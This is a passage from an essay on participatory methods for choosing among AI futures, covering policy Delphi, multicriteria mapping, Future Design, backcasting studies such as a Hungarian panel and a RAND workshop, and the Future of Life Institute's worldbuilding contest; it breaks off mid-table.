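Suppose a country is deciding whether to aim for future A. In the third phase, a trade unionist and a software entrepreneur both oppose it. In the fourth, the unionist writes that a government that doesn't need workers will stop listening to them, and the entrepreneur writes that equal incomes will discourage people from starting companies. In a majority vote, they would have been on the same side. But a constitutional guarantee might win over the unionist, while it would not address the entrepreneur's objection.

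Turoff thought it important to find out whether people disagree because they are uncertain about the consequences or because their interests differ. Research can help with uncertainty, but if the entrepreneur opposes A because he would lose his fortune, another study of incentives is unlikely to change his mind.

Anonymity lets a junior official contradict a minister and lets the minister change position without losing face. It also makes it harder for readers to discover that an argument about the public good came from someone with money at stake.

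The full procedure takes about five rounds, which is a lot to ask of busy people, so organisers usually shorten it to three or four by drafting the obvious issues and options themselves. Turoff recognised that participants' ideas then get less thorough treatment than the organisers' ideas. This puts people who would have framed the question differently at a disadvantage from the start.

Turoff saw the policy Delphi as preparation for a committee, not as a way to make decisions. The committee would start with the options and the arguments already laid out.

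### Stirling's multicriteria mapping

Multicriteria mapping, a method from the British science policy researcher Andy Stirling, gives participants more control over the framing. According to the STEPS Centre's *Multicriteria Mapping*, researchers first developed it in 1997 for a project on genetically modified food that involved industry, government, academics and campaign groups. These groups disagreed about the risks, what the alternatives were and what counted as a benefit.

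In multicriteria mapping, each participant works through the problem separately, usually in an interview. The STEPS Centre's *Methods Vignettes* describes four stages. Participants first review a list of options and can add their own. They then choose their own criteria. Next, they give each option two scores on each criterion, one for optimistic and one for pessimistic conditions, and explain what those conditions are. Finally, they weight the criteria. Scoring takes 60 to 90 minutes and each of the other stages takes 10 to 20, according to the *Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Coburn, Stirling and Bone, 2025).

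The pairs of scores make a real difference. Imagine a mayor who has the same weights as the self-government group. She gives C 95 for self-government if strong communities leave weak ones alone, but only 40 if they bully them. She gives B 80 if officials use their power to overrule the AI tools, and 60 if they get lazy and approve everything. With the other scores as before, her totals are:

| | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
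| --- | --- | --- |
| B | 62 | 74 |
| C | 45 | 78 |

She thinks C is slightly better if communities can be stopped from bullying one another, and much worse if they can't. A survey that asked only for her favourite would have recorded C and missed this condition. Knowing the condition, a government could investigate whether the bullying can be prevented. Stating it might also prompt her to add a fifth option, such as a version of C with a common court that could punish bullies. In a chapter on project appraisal, Coburn and Stirling similarly emphasise that different conditions can call for different actions.

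Coburn, Stirling and Bone's manual shows this kind of uncertainty separately from ambiguity, meaning differences between perspectives. If the mayor's range for C is wide, she is unsure what would happen. If her range is narrow and high while a farmer's is narrow and low, both are sure but they disagree. An average of 60 could describe either case. The manual also treats principles separately from ordinary criteria. This suits a participant who would reject any future without elections, however prosperous, because no weight could express that view.

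Mapping can also challenge a choice that people have stopped noticing. According to the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*, Kenya's agricultural policy was virtually locked in to maize as the way to feed the country. A research team led by John Thompson used mapping to look at ways to move away from maize as well as ways to improve it. AI policy may rest on a similarly unnoticed assumption, for example that each country needs the most capable systems it can get.

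Analysts still influence the results, because to compare dozens of interviews they have to sort the participants into perspectives and the participants' many criteria into a few issues. An analyst who files the mayor under "government" will report different disagreements from one who files her under "rural communities". The software lets analysts try several groupings, and they ought to publish more than one.

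A map of the experts' perspectives can advise a minister even without a single recommendation. If every perspective rejects an option, or every perspective accepts it under the same conditions, she can take that agreement as advice. If not, the experts disagree, and a single recommendation would have hidden that from her. She must then choose whom to disappoint, and voters can hold her responsible for the choice in a way they couldn't if an average of the experts' views had decided it.

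### People who are not in the room

Both methods preserve disagreement among participants, but many people with a great deal at stake never take part. A night-shift nurse may be asleep during the workshop, a carer may be unable to leave her father, and a recent immigrant may not speak the language well enough to argue in it. Organisers can help by paying participants, providing childcare, translating the material or visiting people where they are.

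Weighting participants after the event costs less but works less well. In the Global AI Dialogues' workshops on generative AI, 54 of the 76 participants had a bachelor's degree. If 80 percent of the population had no degree, each of the 22 participants without one would have to count almost ten times as much as a graduate. The totals would then look representative, but 80 percent of the weight would rest on 22 volunteers, who may have little in common with the people without degrees who did not volunteer.

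Some people cannot attend even with good childcare. Babies are too young, people who will be born in 2070 do not exist yet, and people in other countries are seldom included when one government decides, even if its AI systems will replace their jobs. These groups can have influence only if someone else speaks for them.

### Speaking for people not yet born

Tatsuyoshi Saijo, a Japanese economist, has built an approach called Future Design around this problem. Timilsina, Kotani and Nakagawa (2020), in *Exploring the possibility of linking and incorporating Future Design in Backcasting*, describe three ways of bringing future generations into a decision:

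- **Imaginary future generations.** Some participants play people from the future and negotiate with the others.
- **Future ahead and back.** Everyone first imagines being a later generation and says what it would want from the present one. They then return to their own position and decide.
- **Intergenerational accountability.** People write down the reasons for their decision, with advice for later generations, who can read both.

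Researchers have tested these procedures in a game with six "generations" of three players each. The generations play one after another, so later ones can't object to earlier choices. Each generation chooses between a sustainable option and one that pays its members more but reduces the payoff of every later generation. Suppose the sustainable option pays a generation $30, and the other pays $40 but takes $5 from each later generation. If the first generation takes the $40, it gains $10 and costs the other five a total of $25. If every generation does the same, the last one receives $15 instead of $30.

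Kamijo and colleagues published the original experiment, run with Japanese students, in 2017. When players had to deal with a member of an imaginary future generation, 60 percent chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 percent when there was no such member. Nobody's payments depended on this person's feelings, so the difference came from hearing someone speak for the later players or from being asked to speak for them.

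Other researchers ran the game in Bangladesh and Nepal. Timilsina and colleagues report that city dwellers there tended to choose the unsustainable option without any of the three procedures, and that the procedures led more people to choose the sustainable one. In a single-player version, Japanese students also behaved selfishly until they had to imagine themselves in the future and then return to the present.

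Several Japanese towns have used the approach for real decisions, including ones on public finances, forests and waste. Participants imagine living 30 years in the future and discuss the issue from that perspective. In workshops on public finances and forestry, people's policy preferences shifted towards the long term. In other workshops, participants who represented future generations raised problems that the other participants had not considered.

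Timilsina and colleagues conclude that experiments and practice have confirmed that Future Design is robust. They work at a research institute devoted to it, so a sceptic may want more replications by other people. Participants may also guess what the researchers are hoping for, since someone who has just played the role of her own great-granddaughter knows that taking the extra money would look bad.

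Everyone in the game can also see which option is better for later generations, which makes the choice much easier than in life, where nobody can tell which of futures A, B and C would be better for them. One person speaking for the people of 2070 might demand equal incomes because he thinks they will need them, and another might demand strong local communities for the same reason. The two would probably be arguing about their own values in the name of people who cannot correct or dismiss them.

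This makes it hard to decide how much influence such spokespeople should have. If everyone who will ever live counts equally, future generations may outnumber the present one so heavily that the few people speaking for them would, in practice, decide everything. Giving future generations the same weight as any other group would be arbitrary. It seems more sensible to have imaginary future generations raise objections and add options, which they do well, and to leave the final vote to people who can be held accountable for it.

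### Could AI systems be stakeholders?

AI systems are also possible stakeholders, but they may not have interests at all. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the moral philosopher William MacAskill asks what a good society would look like with humans and "trillions of AI beings", and how they could live together in a morally respectable way. He says he has no clue. His question implies that AI systems might deserve some moral consideration, but he does not argue that they should have a say.

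Later in the interview, Rob Wiblin mentions doubts about the legitimacy of handing political power directly to AI models. MacAskill wonders when people will be able to vote for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as president. Wiblin says he might already, but that many people would not. MacAskill thinks this is unlikely to happen soon enough to help with a decade of very rapid change, though he does not call it a bad idea.

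Someone's interests can count without that person having a share in decisions. A baby's suffering counts for a great deal, but babies can't vote. An AI system without feelings might still give better advice than most government ministers. Its advice could improve the scores in a weighted sum, as an engineer's does, without the system having any stakeholder weight of its own.

If each AI system's preferences had the same weight as a person's, a trillion systems would leave 8 billion people with less than 1 percent of the influence. With any weight above zero, the owner of a data centre could also gain influence by making more copies of a system that shared the owner's views, much as the self-government group did by splitting into four organisations. A weight of zero avoids both problems, but if the systems can suffer, a trillion of them could be miserable in future A without lowering its total.

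## Backcasting: working backwards from a preferred future

In backcasting, people describe a future they want and then work backwards from it to the steps that could lead there. Suppose a country has decided whose preferences count and has chosen future B, in which AI systems are controllable tools and people still make the decisions. It could then use backcasting to help decide what to do next year.

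Someone using backcasting first describes the future people want and then works backwards to find how to reach it. Planners usually start from a forecast, which works forward from the present to what will probably happen, and ask how to cope with it. For example, an electricity planner who expects demand to double in twenty years orders more power stations. A planner using backcasting would first work out how much electricity the society people want in twenty years would need, and might find that insulating houses should come before building any power station.

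Quist's *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (2007) reports Karl Dreborg's view that backcasting suits complex problems that require major change, especially if current trends are part of the problem and there is enough time to develop alternatives. Höjer and Mattsson recommend comparing the aim with a forecast first, and backcasting only if the forecast suggests the aim won't be met.

For future B, part of the chain might look like this:

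- In 2045, anyone can ask a human official to reverse an AI system's decision about them.
- So in 2040, officials must still know how to decide such cases without the system.
- So throughout the 2030s, agencies must keep training people and giving them real cases.
- So in 2027, an agency should not sign a ten-year contract that replaces everyone who can do the work.

A forecast that agencies will cut their staff would not have led anyone to question the contract. Each link is a claim that one thing is impossible without another, so critics can test it. For instance, they might argue that officials could stay in practice on simulated cases, which would make the third link only one option among several.

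### From energy planning to public participation

In the 1970s, energy forecasters extended past growth in demand into the future and recommended large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to meet it. The American energy analyst Amory Lovins thought that future demand depended mainly on present policy, so it made more sense to describe desirable energy futures and ask which policies would lead to them. He called this "backwards-looking analysis". In 1982 John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, proposed the name "energy backcasting" and turned Lovins's principles into six steps. The central step was to model the economy in the final year and calculate how much energy it would use. Robinson wanted to compare how feasible different energy futures were and how each would affect society, politics and the environment, rather than produce blueprints.

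In Robinson's early version of backcasting, the criteria for a good future came from outside the analysis, and Quist notes that the method did not specify who would set them. From the early 1990s, Dutch researchers invited companies, public agencies and interest groups to take part, first in a government programme on sustainable technology. The programme aimed to meet people's needs with a twentieth of the environmental burden within about 40 years. Senior people in ministries and industry had approved this aim before the individual studies began, so the participants did not choose it.

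In 2003 Robinson described a "second generation" of backcasting, in which the desired future emerges from the process. Residents of a river basin in western Canada used a computer model to build scenarios of its future, revising their choices until they liked the results better. Someone might start by asking for large houses, see how much farmland they would cover, and settle for smaller ones. This lets people see the trade-offs in their preferences before they commit to them. It also gives the model's designers a lot of influence, because users cannot see a trade-off that the model leaves out.

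Backcasting studies now have quite different purposes. Quist, Wittmayer and colleagues, in *Combining backcasting and transition management in the community arena*, list four kinds, which focus on meeting a target, on the pathway, on an agenda for action, or on participation itself. A workshop focused on participation may give people new ideas without producing a target, and its organisers need not consider that a failure.

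### The five stages

Quist and Vergragt (2006), in *Past and future backcasting*, proposed a common framework for participatory studies. As Quist sets it out, it has five stages:

1. Strategic problem orientation: participants study the problem and agree on aims and basic assumptions, unless a sponsor has already set them.
2. Future vision: they describe a desirable future.
3. Backcasting analysis: they look back from that future and work out which changes would have led to it.
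4. Elaboration and agenda: they examine the future in more detail and draw up a list of follow-up actions.
5. Embedding: they try to get organisations to adopt the results and act on them.

Groups often move back and forth between stages. One Dutch project envisioned "novel protein foods", made from sources other than animals, replacing 40 percent of meat by 2040. According to slides from TU Delft (2007), 30 researchers and nine institutes worked on the project. This vision is close to a target, because it has a date and a number, and a government that adopted it could not spend its whole food research budget on livestock.

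The third stage gives the method its name, but Quist considers it the least developed part. A group can go through all five stages and still produce a list in which the steps for 2040 do not follow from those for 2030. Numbers help expose such gaps. The planners in Zealand, for instance, learned from their energy figures that their region could not reach its goal without large savings. A 2011 workshop reviewed 15 backcasting studies, and PBL's *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures* reports that both participation and quantification were essential in all of them.

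### A Hungarian panel imagines AI in 2060

Köves, Feher and colleagues (2024), in *Entangled AI*, searched the leading journals and found no earlier backcasting study of the future of AI in general. They ran one in Hungary in the summer of 2022. Their panel had 16 members, mostly AI developers, other IT specialists and academics, along with a lawyer and a journalist. All were white and only one was a woman. The researchers had tried to find a more varied group, and write that the panel unfortunately reflects who develops AI in Hungary. People who expected to lose their jobs to AI, such as call-centre workers, might have described a different future.

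The panel met for two one-day workshops. On the first day, its members moved between small groups and wrote short headlines from an ideal future. The researchers combined these into a single vision, which the members reviewed and revised before the second day. Small groups then set goals for 2060 in four areas and chose the steps needed by 2050, 2040 and 2025. The sessions took about ten hours. The panel spent one hour on the problem, five on the vision and four on working backwards, which is little time to plan for 38 years.

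Afterwards the researchers spent another ten hours drawing a systems map, a diagram with arrows from each factor to the factors it strengthens or weakens. They took the factors from the vision, the goals and the steps, and the arrows from the participants' arguments. They also came up with the name "entangled AI", borrowed from quantum physics, for a future in which AI, people, society and nature depend on one another.

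Individual well-being is at the centre of the map, with arrows from ten other factors. Participants did not discuss what well-being leads to, and the researchers conclude that participants saw it as the ultimate aim. Ecological sustainability, social justice, social well-being and social resilience each have at least four incoming arrows. The vision is for all of these to be in balance, but it includes no weights, so a town could not use it to decide whether to accept a data centre that would make residents better off but drain a marsh.

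Some factors have only outgoing arrows. These are the preconditions, which the participants thought the whole system needed:

- People respect the Earth's capacity to regenerate.
- They are willing to solve some problems with simple technology or none.
- They continue to oversee how AI develops, even once it can develop itself, and make explicit ethical choices about which technologies to accept.
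- AI is open source, and anyone can find out who made a system, how and why.
- People can influence collective decisions.
- Society rewards useful activities besides paid work, so that people can be "human beings rather than human doings".

The map shows what human oversight would make possible, but no arrows lead into the preconditions, so it doesn't explain how oversight would come about. This is a serious gap, since a backcast is supposed to explain how people get what they want. For example, the map does not show who would stop a company that could gain an advantage by letting its AI systems improve themselves faster than anyone can check.

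### Targets and hopes in the Hungarian vision

The article attaches no numbers to these aims. Some are nevertheless close to being targets, while others rule out almost nothing:

| What the panel wanted | What it amounts to | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can opt out of using AI | Nearly a target | Which services, and by when |
| Anyone can inspect how an AI system works | Nearly a target | Which systems, and whether dangerous ones are exempt |
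| AI's environmental burden stays within what the planet can bear | A threshold | How much of the total AI may use |
| People oversee AI's development | A threshold | Who can stop what |
| Profit becomes a less dominant motive | A direction | How far, and by what means |
| Well-being, justice and harmony with nature | General hopes | Any choice they would exclude |

The first would become a target if a government promised that by 2028 every public office would serve people who refuse to use AI, at no extra cost and without a longer wait. To keep that promise, the government would have to stop closing its counters now.

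The researchers' own recommendations are less like targets, because a government could follow all of them and still adopt any AI policy. They advise combining technical and social ideas in debates about AI, using backcasting more often, and regularly using experts' visions to inform policy.

The panel met a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and its timeline is now badly outdated. As of December 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. The participants expected AI to become fully capable of developing itself, and their demand that people keep overseeing it may become urgent within a few years. But their first deadline, 2025, has passed, and the next is 2040, so many of the most important choices could fall between the two.

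The year 2060 may still help people think about what sort of life they want, but the steps should probably be tied to conditions instead of dates. For example, a government could require that an outside body have the power to halt an AI system before any company lets that system run research without human review. This rule would work whether such systems arrived in 2027 or 2047. It would also help for panels to meet repeatedly, as Köves and colleagues suggest.

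### Adding history: the RAND workshop

Two years after the Hungarian study, RAND and the Long Run Institute tried backcasting from 2045 at a one-day workshop in Washington on 12 June 2024. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn et al., 2025) describes the workshop. The organisers worried that AI might change society more than participants could imagine. They hoped history would make the discussion more realistic and remind people how different the past was, and therefore how different the future could be.

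The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each main party. Most already had some connection with RAND or the Long Run Institute. They had no shared vision of a good future with AI and no time to write one, so the organisers gave them two:

- In "Rising Choir", people govern themselves directly through an open-source AI tool that gathers and combines the opinions of billions. There are two humanoid robots per person, the robots do over 95 percent of daily tasks, and the world economy is twenty times as large.
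- In "The Singularis", people with AI enhancements live in harmony with people without them. AI systems allocate resources, everyone has a basic income, and people spend ten hours a week on community projects.

The first scenario came from a competition run by the group Existential Hope, and RAND staff wrote the second to balance it with a less decentralised society. One group worked on each scenario, imagining that they had written a best-seller in 2045 explaining how AI had surprisingly led to a good world. They had to say what people did between 2025 and 2030, what happened next, and which surprises helped or got in the way. A journalist then interviewed a spokesperson from each group as if the book had just come out.

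The participants heard about three historical cases. The first was about machines that replaced workers during industrialisation, when growth sometimes came with stagnant wages and rising inequality. The second was about technologies such as electricity, which took decades to raise productivity and led to speculative bubbles. The third was about American monopolies in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The groups then revised their pathways.

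In the morning, the "Rising Choir" group mostly criticised its scenario. Its members doubted that a decentralised movement would build the opinion tool, since a single company runs TikTok. They also questioned the twentyfold growth, which would require the world economy to grow by about 15 percent a year from 2024. The other group did more backcasting. It imagined patients demanding AI implants for chronic illnesses, regulators approving them, and the treatments gradually giving people abilities that nobody had before. This raised the question of who would decide which enhancements to allow.

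In the broader discussions after lunch, one group considered how to rebuild institutions designed for the twentieth century, and the other discussed investment and regulation. Participants worried that a few companies would control essential AI services, and that governments had too little expertise to regulate them. Some thought AI services might eventually need the same kind of regulation as electricity or water. The proceedings also call for governance that balances innovation with the public good, but almost any policy fits that description, so it hardly serves as a target.

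Lempert and colleagues think the historical cases helped to shift the discussion, but they acknowledge that nobody formally evaluated this. The change could have had other causes, since by the afternoon the participants had already voiced their objections to the scenarios and got to know one another. The organisers suggest surveying people before and after, and running some workshops without the history for comparison. They would also like participants to write their own scenarios, with more detail and data on subjects such as jobs and the distribution of wealth, even if this takes a second day. And they want a wider range of participants, including ordinary citizens and marginalised communities.

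Letting participants write the scenarios would probably help most. In an earlier RAND study, participants worked backwards from an America without traffic deaths, a future they already wanted. Participants in the AI workshop spent much of the morning considering whether to believe in futures other people had written.

### What happens after the workshop

Few researchers have checked whether exercises like these change anything. Musch and von Streit write in *(Un)intended effects of participation in sustainability science* (2020) that few studies still link participatory research to its effects. Backcasting researchers have often given little attention to putting their results into practice, and Quist, Wittmayer and colleagues call follow-up "more an add-on" in the approach.

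Quist's thesis is the main exception. He used interviews and documents to find out what had become of three Dutch projects five to ten years later:

| Project | Subject | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novel Protein Foods (1993–97) | Alternatives to meat | Considerable activity in research and business, some in government and among the public |
| Multiple Sustainable Land-use (1993–97) | Combining farming with nature, recreation and water management | Considerable activity, mostly in research |
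| Sustainable Household Nutrition (1998–2000) | How households buy, cook and eat food | Very little |

Even the two successful projects had led only to niches, small areas of activity that had not yet changed the wider food system. Government paid for most of the follow-up, though in the protein project companies also invested in developing products and bringing them to market.

The successful projects tended to have support from the leaders of the participating organisations and "vision champions" who kept promoting the idea. Participants were more involved and sometimes contributed money. Having several visions instead of one, or focusing strongly on academic results, made follow-up less likely. Individuals changed their minds about the problem fairly easily, but groups seldom did so together.

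These findings are plausible, but three projects are too few to separate one cause from another. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the workshops, since Dutch companies might have developed meat substitutes anyway. Quist was also assessing some of his own work, since he had conducted the household study and worked on a project about meat alternatives in the same programme. But the household study did worst, so he does not seem to have favoured his own work.

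The finding about single visions is awkward for anyone who wants a preferable future to be open to challenge. A single vision gives companies and ministries a clearer idea of what to do, but doesn't let people compare values as several visions would. A country might therefore compare futures A, B and C in public first, then start a full backcast only for the one it chooses.

### Who chooses the vision, and who controls the path?

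Whoever selects the panel has a lot of influence over the vision. Pesch and Quist (2010), in *Sustainable Innovation Backcasting and Participatory Decision Making*, find no fixed method for deciding who counts as a stakeholder, an expert or a member of the public. They answer that backcasting does not claim to represent the public. Organisers bring in people with different perspectives so that they will raise a wide range of objections to a design, and so that some of them will help carry it out. This is a good answer for meat substitutes, which shoppers can choose not to buy, but people cannot opt out of a new economic system. If a government wants to follow a panel's vision of life with AI, it should at least give parliament and the public a chance to reject it first.

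Pesch and Quist also point out that the people with enough influence to carry out a vision usually depend most on the way things are now. They suggest that a distant date can act like Rawls's veil of ignorance and free participants from their present interests. It probably does at the start. The head of a software company may happily agree that everyone should share ownership of AI in 2060, when he will have retired. But once the group has worked back to 2027, somebody will ask him to publish his code. Discussing the early steps can expose a disagreement that was hidden when the group discussed the vision, provided the group has time to get that far.

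They also see some advantage in vague visions. Environmentalists and companies could cooperate on "sustainable development" partly because the two groups understood it differently. "AI that benefits everyone" might help rivals cooperate in the same way, at least until they have to turn it into a specific target.

Another objection is that a path assumes control nobody has. Hungary cannot decide how quickly American and Chinese companies improve their models, and even those companies have competitors. Pesch and Quist cite Armin Grunwald's argument that long-term goals require an authoritarian style of politics. A government determined to follow a plan for 40 years might have to stop voters from changing it.

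Backcasters can reply that they revise their visions as they go. Quist found that the Dutch visions kept enough of their content to guide people while new participants adjusted the rest. Ignoring the distant future does not avoid the problem, since an agency that signs a ten-year contract has made a choice about the next decade even if it never considered that far ahead.

The objection is much stronger against long chains of steps than against first steps. Suppose a path has five steps and each has a 70 percent chance of going to plan, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all five do is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. It would be unwise to commit substantial resources to a first step that is useful only if the other four succeed. Training officials to decide cases without AI is a better first step, because it would be useful in a power cut even if future B never arrived. Lempert and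 colleagues similarly hope that people who disagree about utopia can find near-term policies that suit many versions of it.

People can also work backwards from a future they want to avoid, as Robinson pointed out in 1990. If a group did this for a version of B in which officials approve everything the tools suggest, it might notice the need for practice much sooner. The RAND workshop, however, deliberately set aside the risk of catastrophe, and Köves and colleagues consider it an advantage that backcasting steered their panel away from pessimistic outcomes.

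### Practising the future now

Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026), in *Walking together by asking questions*, propose combining backcasting with prefiguration, which means living now the way people want to live in the future. For example, a movement that wants a more democratic society might run its own meetings without leaders. After reviewing 118 publications, they conclude that backcasters are better at analysing systems and planning, but often leave the acting to others. People who practise prefiguration act at once, but could benefit from more structured methods.

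Their framework has three "spaces", which people can enter in any order:

- In "desirable futures", they agree on principles to guide them, without fixing an end point.
- In "lived reality", they examine how things are now, why, and where change could begin.
- In "prefigurative being", they try out new practices and invite others to join.

A town that liked future C could set up an AI system owned by its residents, who would decide together what data it may use and what it may do. Within a year or two, they would learn whether people come to the meetings and whether a few enthusiasts take over. This would be direct evidence, long before 2060, about whether local ownership gives people a real say.

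Saglietti and colleagues describe the framework as preliminary and call for practical tests. The framework would work better for some futures than for others. For example, if a hundred people received a secure income and stopped working, they would still live among neighbours with jobs, under a government that still needed workers. Their experience could show whether they missed having a job, but not whether a government would listen to citizens whose work it no longer needed.

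The framework also lets people revise their aims along the way, which makes it harder to tell whether they have failed. The town could address this by setting a test before it starts. For example, it could require that the design be changed or abandoned if fewer than a third of residents vote on the system's rules in the first year.

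## Worldbuilding: describing a good future in detail

Worldbuilding means describing an imagined future society in enough detail to examine how it works and whether people want it. People can use it to examine a whole society in which AI does nearly all the work, which nobody can try out. A town that runs its own AI system can try out only a small part of future C.

The word "worldbuilding" comes from fiction. Aguirre explains it with Star Wars in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). The Star Wars world has rules. For example, travelling faster than light is easy and building very intelligent machines is hard. Its planets, ships and politics fit those rules, so viewers would notice if something from Star Trek appeared.

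A worldbuild would illustrate privacy in a good future by describing what happens when a woman asks the AI system at her clinic not to tell her husband that she is pregnant. A list of criteria for a good future might simply include privacy, and a backcast might include a privacy law in 2031.

### What detail adds

Suppose the people who favour future C list self-government and privacy among their criteria. Writing a day in the life of one resident can show how the two conflict. The town's AI system infers from the shopping of Marek, a baker, that he has started drinking again. In a fair vote last year, which Marek took part in, the residents chose to let the system warn families about health risks, so his brother-in-law knows by lunchtime.

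Supporters of C now have to say whether a majority may decide who learns such things. Readers may also discover that they dislike something nobody had listed, such as living where the neighbours run the machine.

Aguirre makes the same point with a self-driving car. Once a character gets into one, the writer has to decide who owns it, what it does if the passenger has been drinking, and whether it spies on him. At a 2019 worldbuilding meeting, a group of 40 to 50 people came up with the idea of AI assistants that have a legal duty to act in their user's interest, as doctors and lawyers do. Aguirre says the idea led to two published papers, and he doubts that he and his colleagues would have thought along those lines without the exercise. A lawyer might have had the same idea without worldbuilding. The idea is close to a target, because a government that adopted it could not allow assistants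 that secretly work for a shop.

Detail can also mislead, because each added detail makes a description less likely to come true as a whole but can make it more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were on average more than three times as high, although their scenario required both the suspension and an invasion.

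### The Future of Life Institute's contest

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* offered up to $100,000 for plausible and hopeful worlds with advanced AI. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The organisers thought that films and books were overwhelmingly dystopian, and they fixed several facts about the world in advance:

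- The year is 2045, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) has existed for at least five years.
- AI is changing one industry after another.
- Power remains uneasily balanced between the US, the EU and China, while India, Africa and South America are catching up.
- Humanity has avoided large wars and worldwide disasters.
- Life is far from a dystopia, and people have good reason for hope.

Each team had to submit a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with two events and one statistic per year, two short stories about a day in 2045, answers to 14 questions, and a piece of art, music or video. A full timeline needed at least 46 events, which were very unlikely to all happen as written. This is a reason not to use a winning timeline as a schedule, but it is not an objection to the contest, since the organisers did not ask for predictions.

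The contest attracted 144 teams, with 352 people from 44 countries. Staff reviewed the entries and passed the best to a panel of judges (Jones, 2022, *FLI April 2022 Newsletter*). The judges picked 20 finalists. The public then had a month to comment, and the judges were to consider the comments when ranking the finalists. First prize was $20,000, with more for larger teams to encourage collaboration.

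The Future of Life Institute's rules required peace, several centres of power and human control of AGI, so entrants didn't have to defend those values. They had a real choice on other matters. The institute asked them whether one AI system dominated the rest, whether wealth was more or less equal than in 2022, how long the richest 1 percent and the poorest 20 percent lived, and which human rights were respected more in the US than in 2022 and which were respected less. Asking which rights were respected less is useful for any description of a utopia, because it makes losses harder to leave out.

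None of the 14 questions asked why the team's world was better than another. The organisers said they were not promoting a particular future and wanted suggestions for how people had overcome major problems. So the entries probably contained many mechanisms and preferences, but arguments for those preferences only where a team chose to add them.

### Playing on easy mode

When the institute announced the contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, several readers objected that the rules contradicted one another. They expected AGI to lead to far more powerful systems within a couple of years, and doubted that the US, the EU and China would still be balancing one another after five years. One of the organisers replied that he wanted a scenario that was interesting but "not too interesting", and that changing one thing at a time was deliberately conservative. He also cited the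 forecasting site Metaculus, which gave about a 20 percent chance that the step from AGI to far more powerful systems would take more than 60 months. That forecast supports treating the scenario as possible, but it also suggests that entrants were planning for a case forecasters thought rather unlikely.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a more useful criticism. He asked readers to imagine a similar contest in January 2020, with prizes for hopeful stories about Covid-19. Writers would make the virus less infectious and masks more effective than they really were, and a government that relied on the stories would choose bad policies. He thought entrants should be free to describe actions that are very hard to carry out, since people can still attempt them, but not to make convenient assumptions about facts no one can change, such as how difficult it is to make AI systems safe.

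The distinction between good outcomes that people bring about and lucky ones is useful for every method that starts from a preferred future. If future B is good only because capable tools happen to be easy to control, describing it gives engineers nothing to do, but if it is good because governments paid for ten years of inspections, they could start paying for them now. An organiser agreed that outcomes people bring about are more interesting than lucky ones, and said the team would consider changing the rules to emphasise this. One finalist later admitted that he had made adopting new institutions, such as markets for betting on future events, look easy. He hoped the story would motivate people to do the work.

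### What the winning worlds had in common

The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Imagine A World* (2023) covers the eight entries that won first, second or third prize. Topics in its episode titles include new governance mechanisms, "digital nations untethered to geography", AI advisers that improve decisions, and communication with animals. In the first-prize winner, "To Light", AI developers agree on an inspection process that exposes dangers before they release a system (Future of Life Institute, 2023). In "Core Central", which won second prize, a single AGI system helps govern the whole world.

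At least five of the eight therefore rely on new ways of making decisions or working together, as well as better machines. This is partly because the organisers asked every team for a new social institution. The teams' answers differed, though: people who want to choose their own digital nation would probably not want one central system for everybody.

Some of the winners doubted that their own worlds were plausible. "Hall of Mirrors" shared third prize, but one of its creators says in the Future of Life Institute podcast about it that he expects AGI to arrive much more slowly than in the story. He calls it "extremely contrived" that people could develop AGI so fast and still be careful enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. A story like this can still help people decide what future they want, but its prize isn't evidence that they can achieve that future.

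### Tool AI and d/acc

The institute's later projects use fewer fixed rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* lists *Tomorrow's AI*, a website with 13 scenarios, some good and some bad, which leaves readers to decide which they prefer. It also lists AI Pathways, which the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, published in August 2025. AI Pathways describes two hopeful futures, drawing on the views of people prominent in technology and policy:

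- In the **Tool AI** future, advanced but controllable systems speed up progress without replacing humans.
- In the **d/acc** future, people speed up technology that is decentralised, democratic and defensive. The name is short for "defensive acceleration", and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, introduced it in 2023.

Like the invented futures B and C, both definitions contain the values that make the future attractive. "Without replacing humans" is good by definition only for someone who already thinks replacing humans is bad. A warehouse worker with a ruined back might prefer future A, with its equal incomes and little paid work, and the definition gives him no reason to change his mind. An argument for Tool AI would have to explain what he would lose in a world where AI does replace people.

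Detail would also show whether the values are compatible. Suppose a controllable tool lets one translator do the work of ten. The tool has not replaced humans, but nine of every ten translators will need other jobs unless people buy much more translation, so the promise of Tool AI may not hold for them. The three Ds can also conflict. Voters might democratically choose to centralise, and a good defence against an epidemic may require every community to share its data, even if some would rather not.

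Publishing two futures instead of one lets readers compare what each gives up. The Tool AI future might be easier to supervise because inspectors would have fewer developers to visit. The d/acc future might be safer if the inspectors were corrupt.

### Ten criteria for a vision

The sustainability scientists Arnim Wiek and David Iwaniec published ten quality criteria for visions in 2014. "Core Central" is a good test case for them because it is specific enough to disagree with. Seven academics, mostly from two research centres at Cambridge, created it. According to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest*, AGI has existed for five years in this world, and nearly every country has joined the "Cores" system. People meet the system through Avatars, which look human and friendly, and work as teachers, doctors, therapists and companions. CSER reports that the Avatars have some individuality but exchange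 information with Core Central almost constantly. The Future of Life Institute adds that the system eventually takes the world "beyond" nation states.

| Criterion | A good vision... | "Core Central" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visionary | departs boldly from the present | Yes, since nation states lose their central place |
| Sustainable | respects environmental limits and fairness | The contest demanded only that there be no catastrophe, which is much less |
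| Systemic | shows how its parts are connected | Yes, since one system links governments, schools and clinics |
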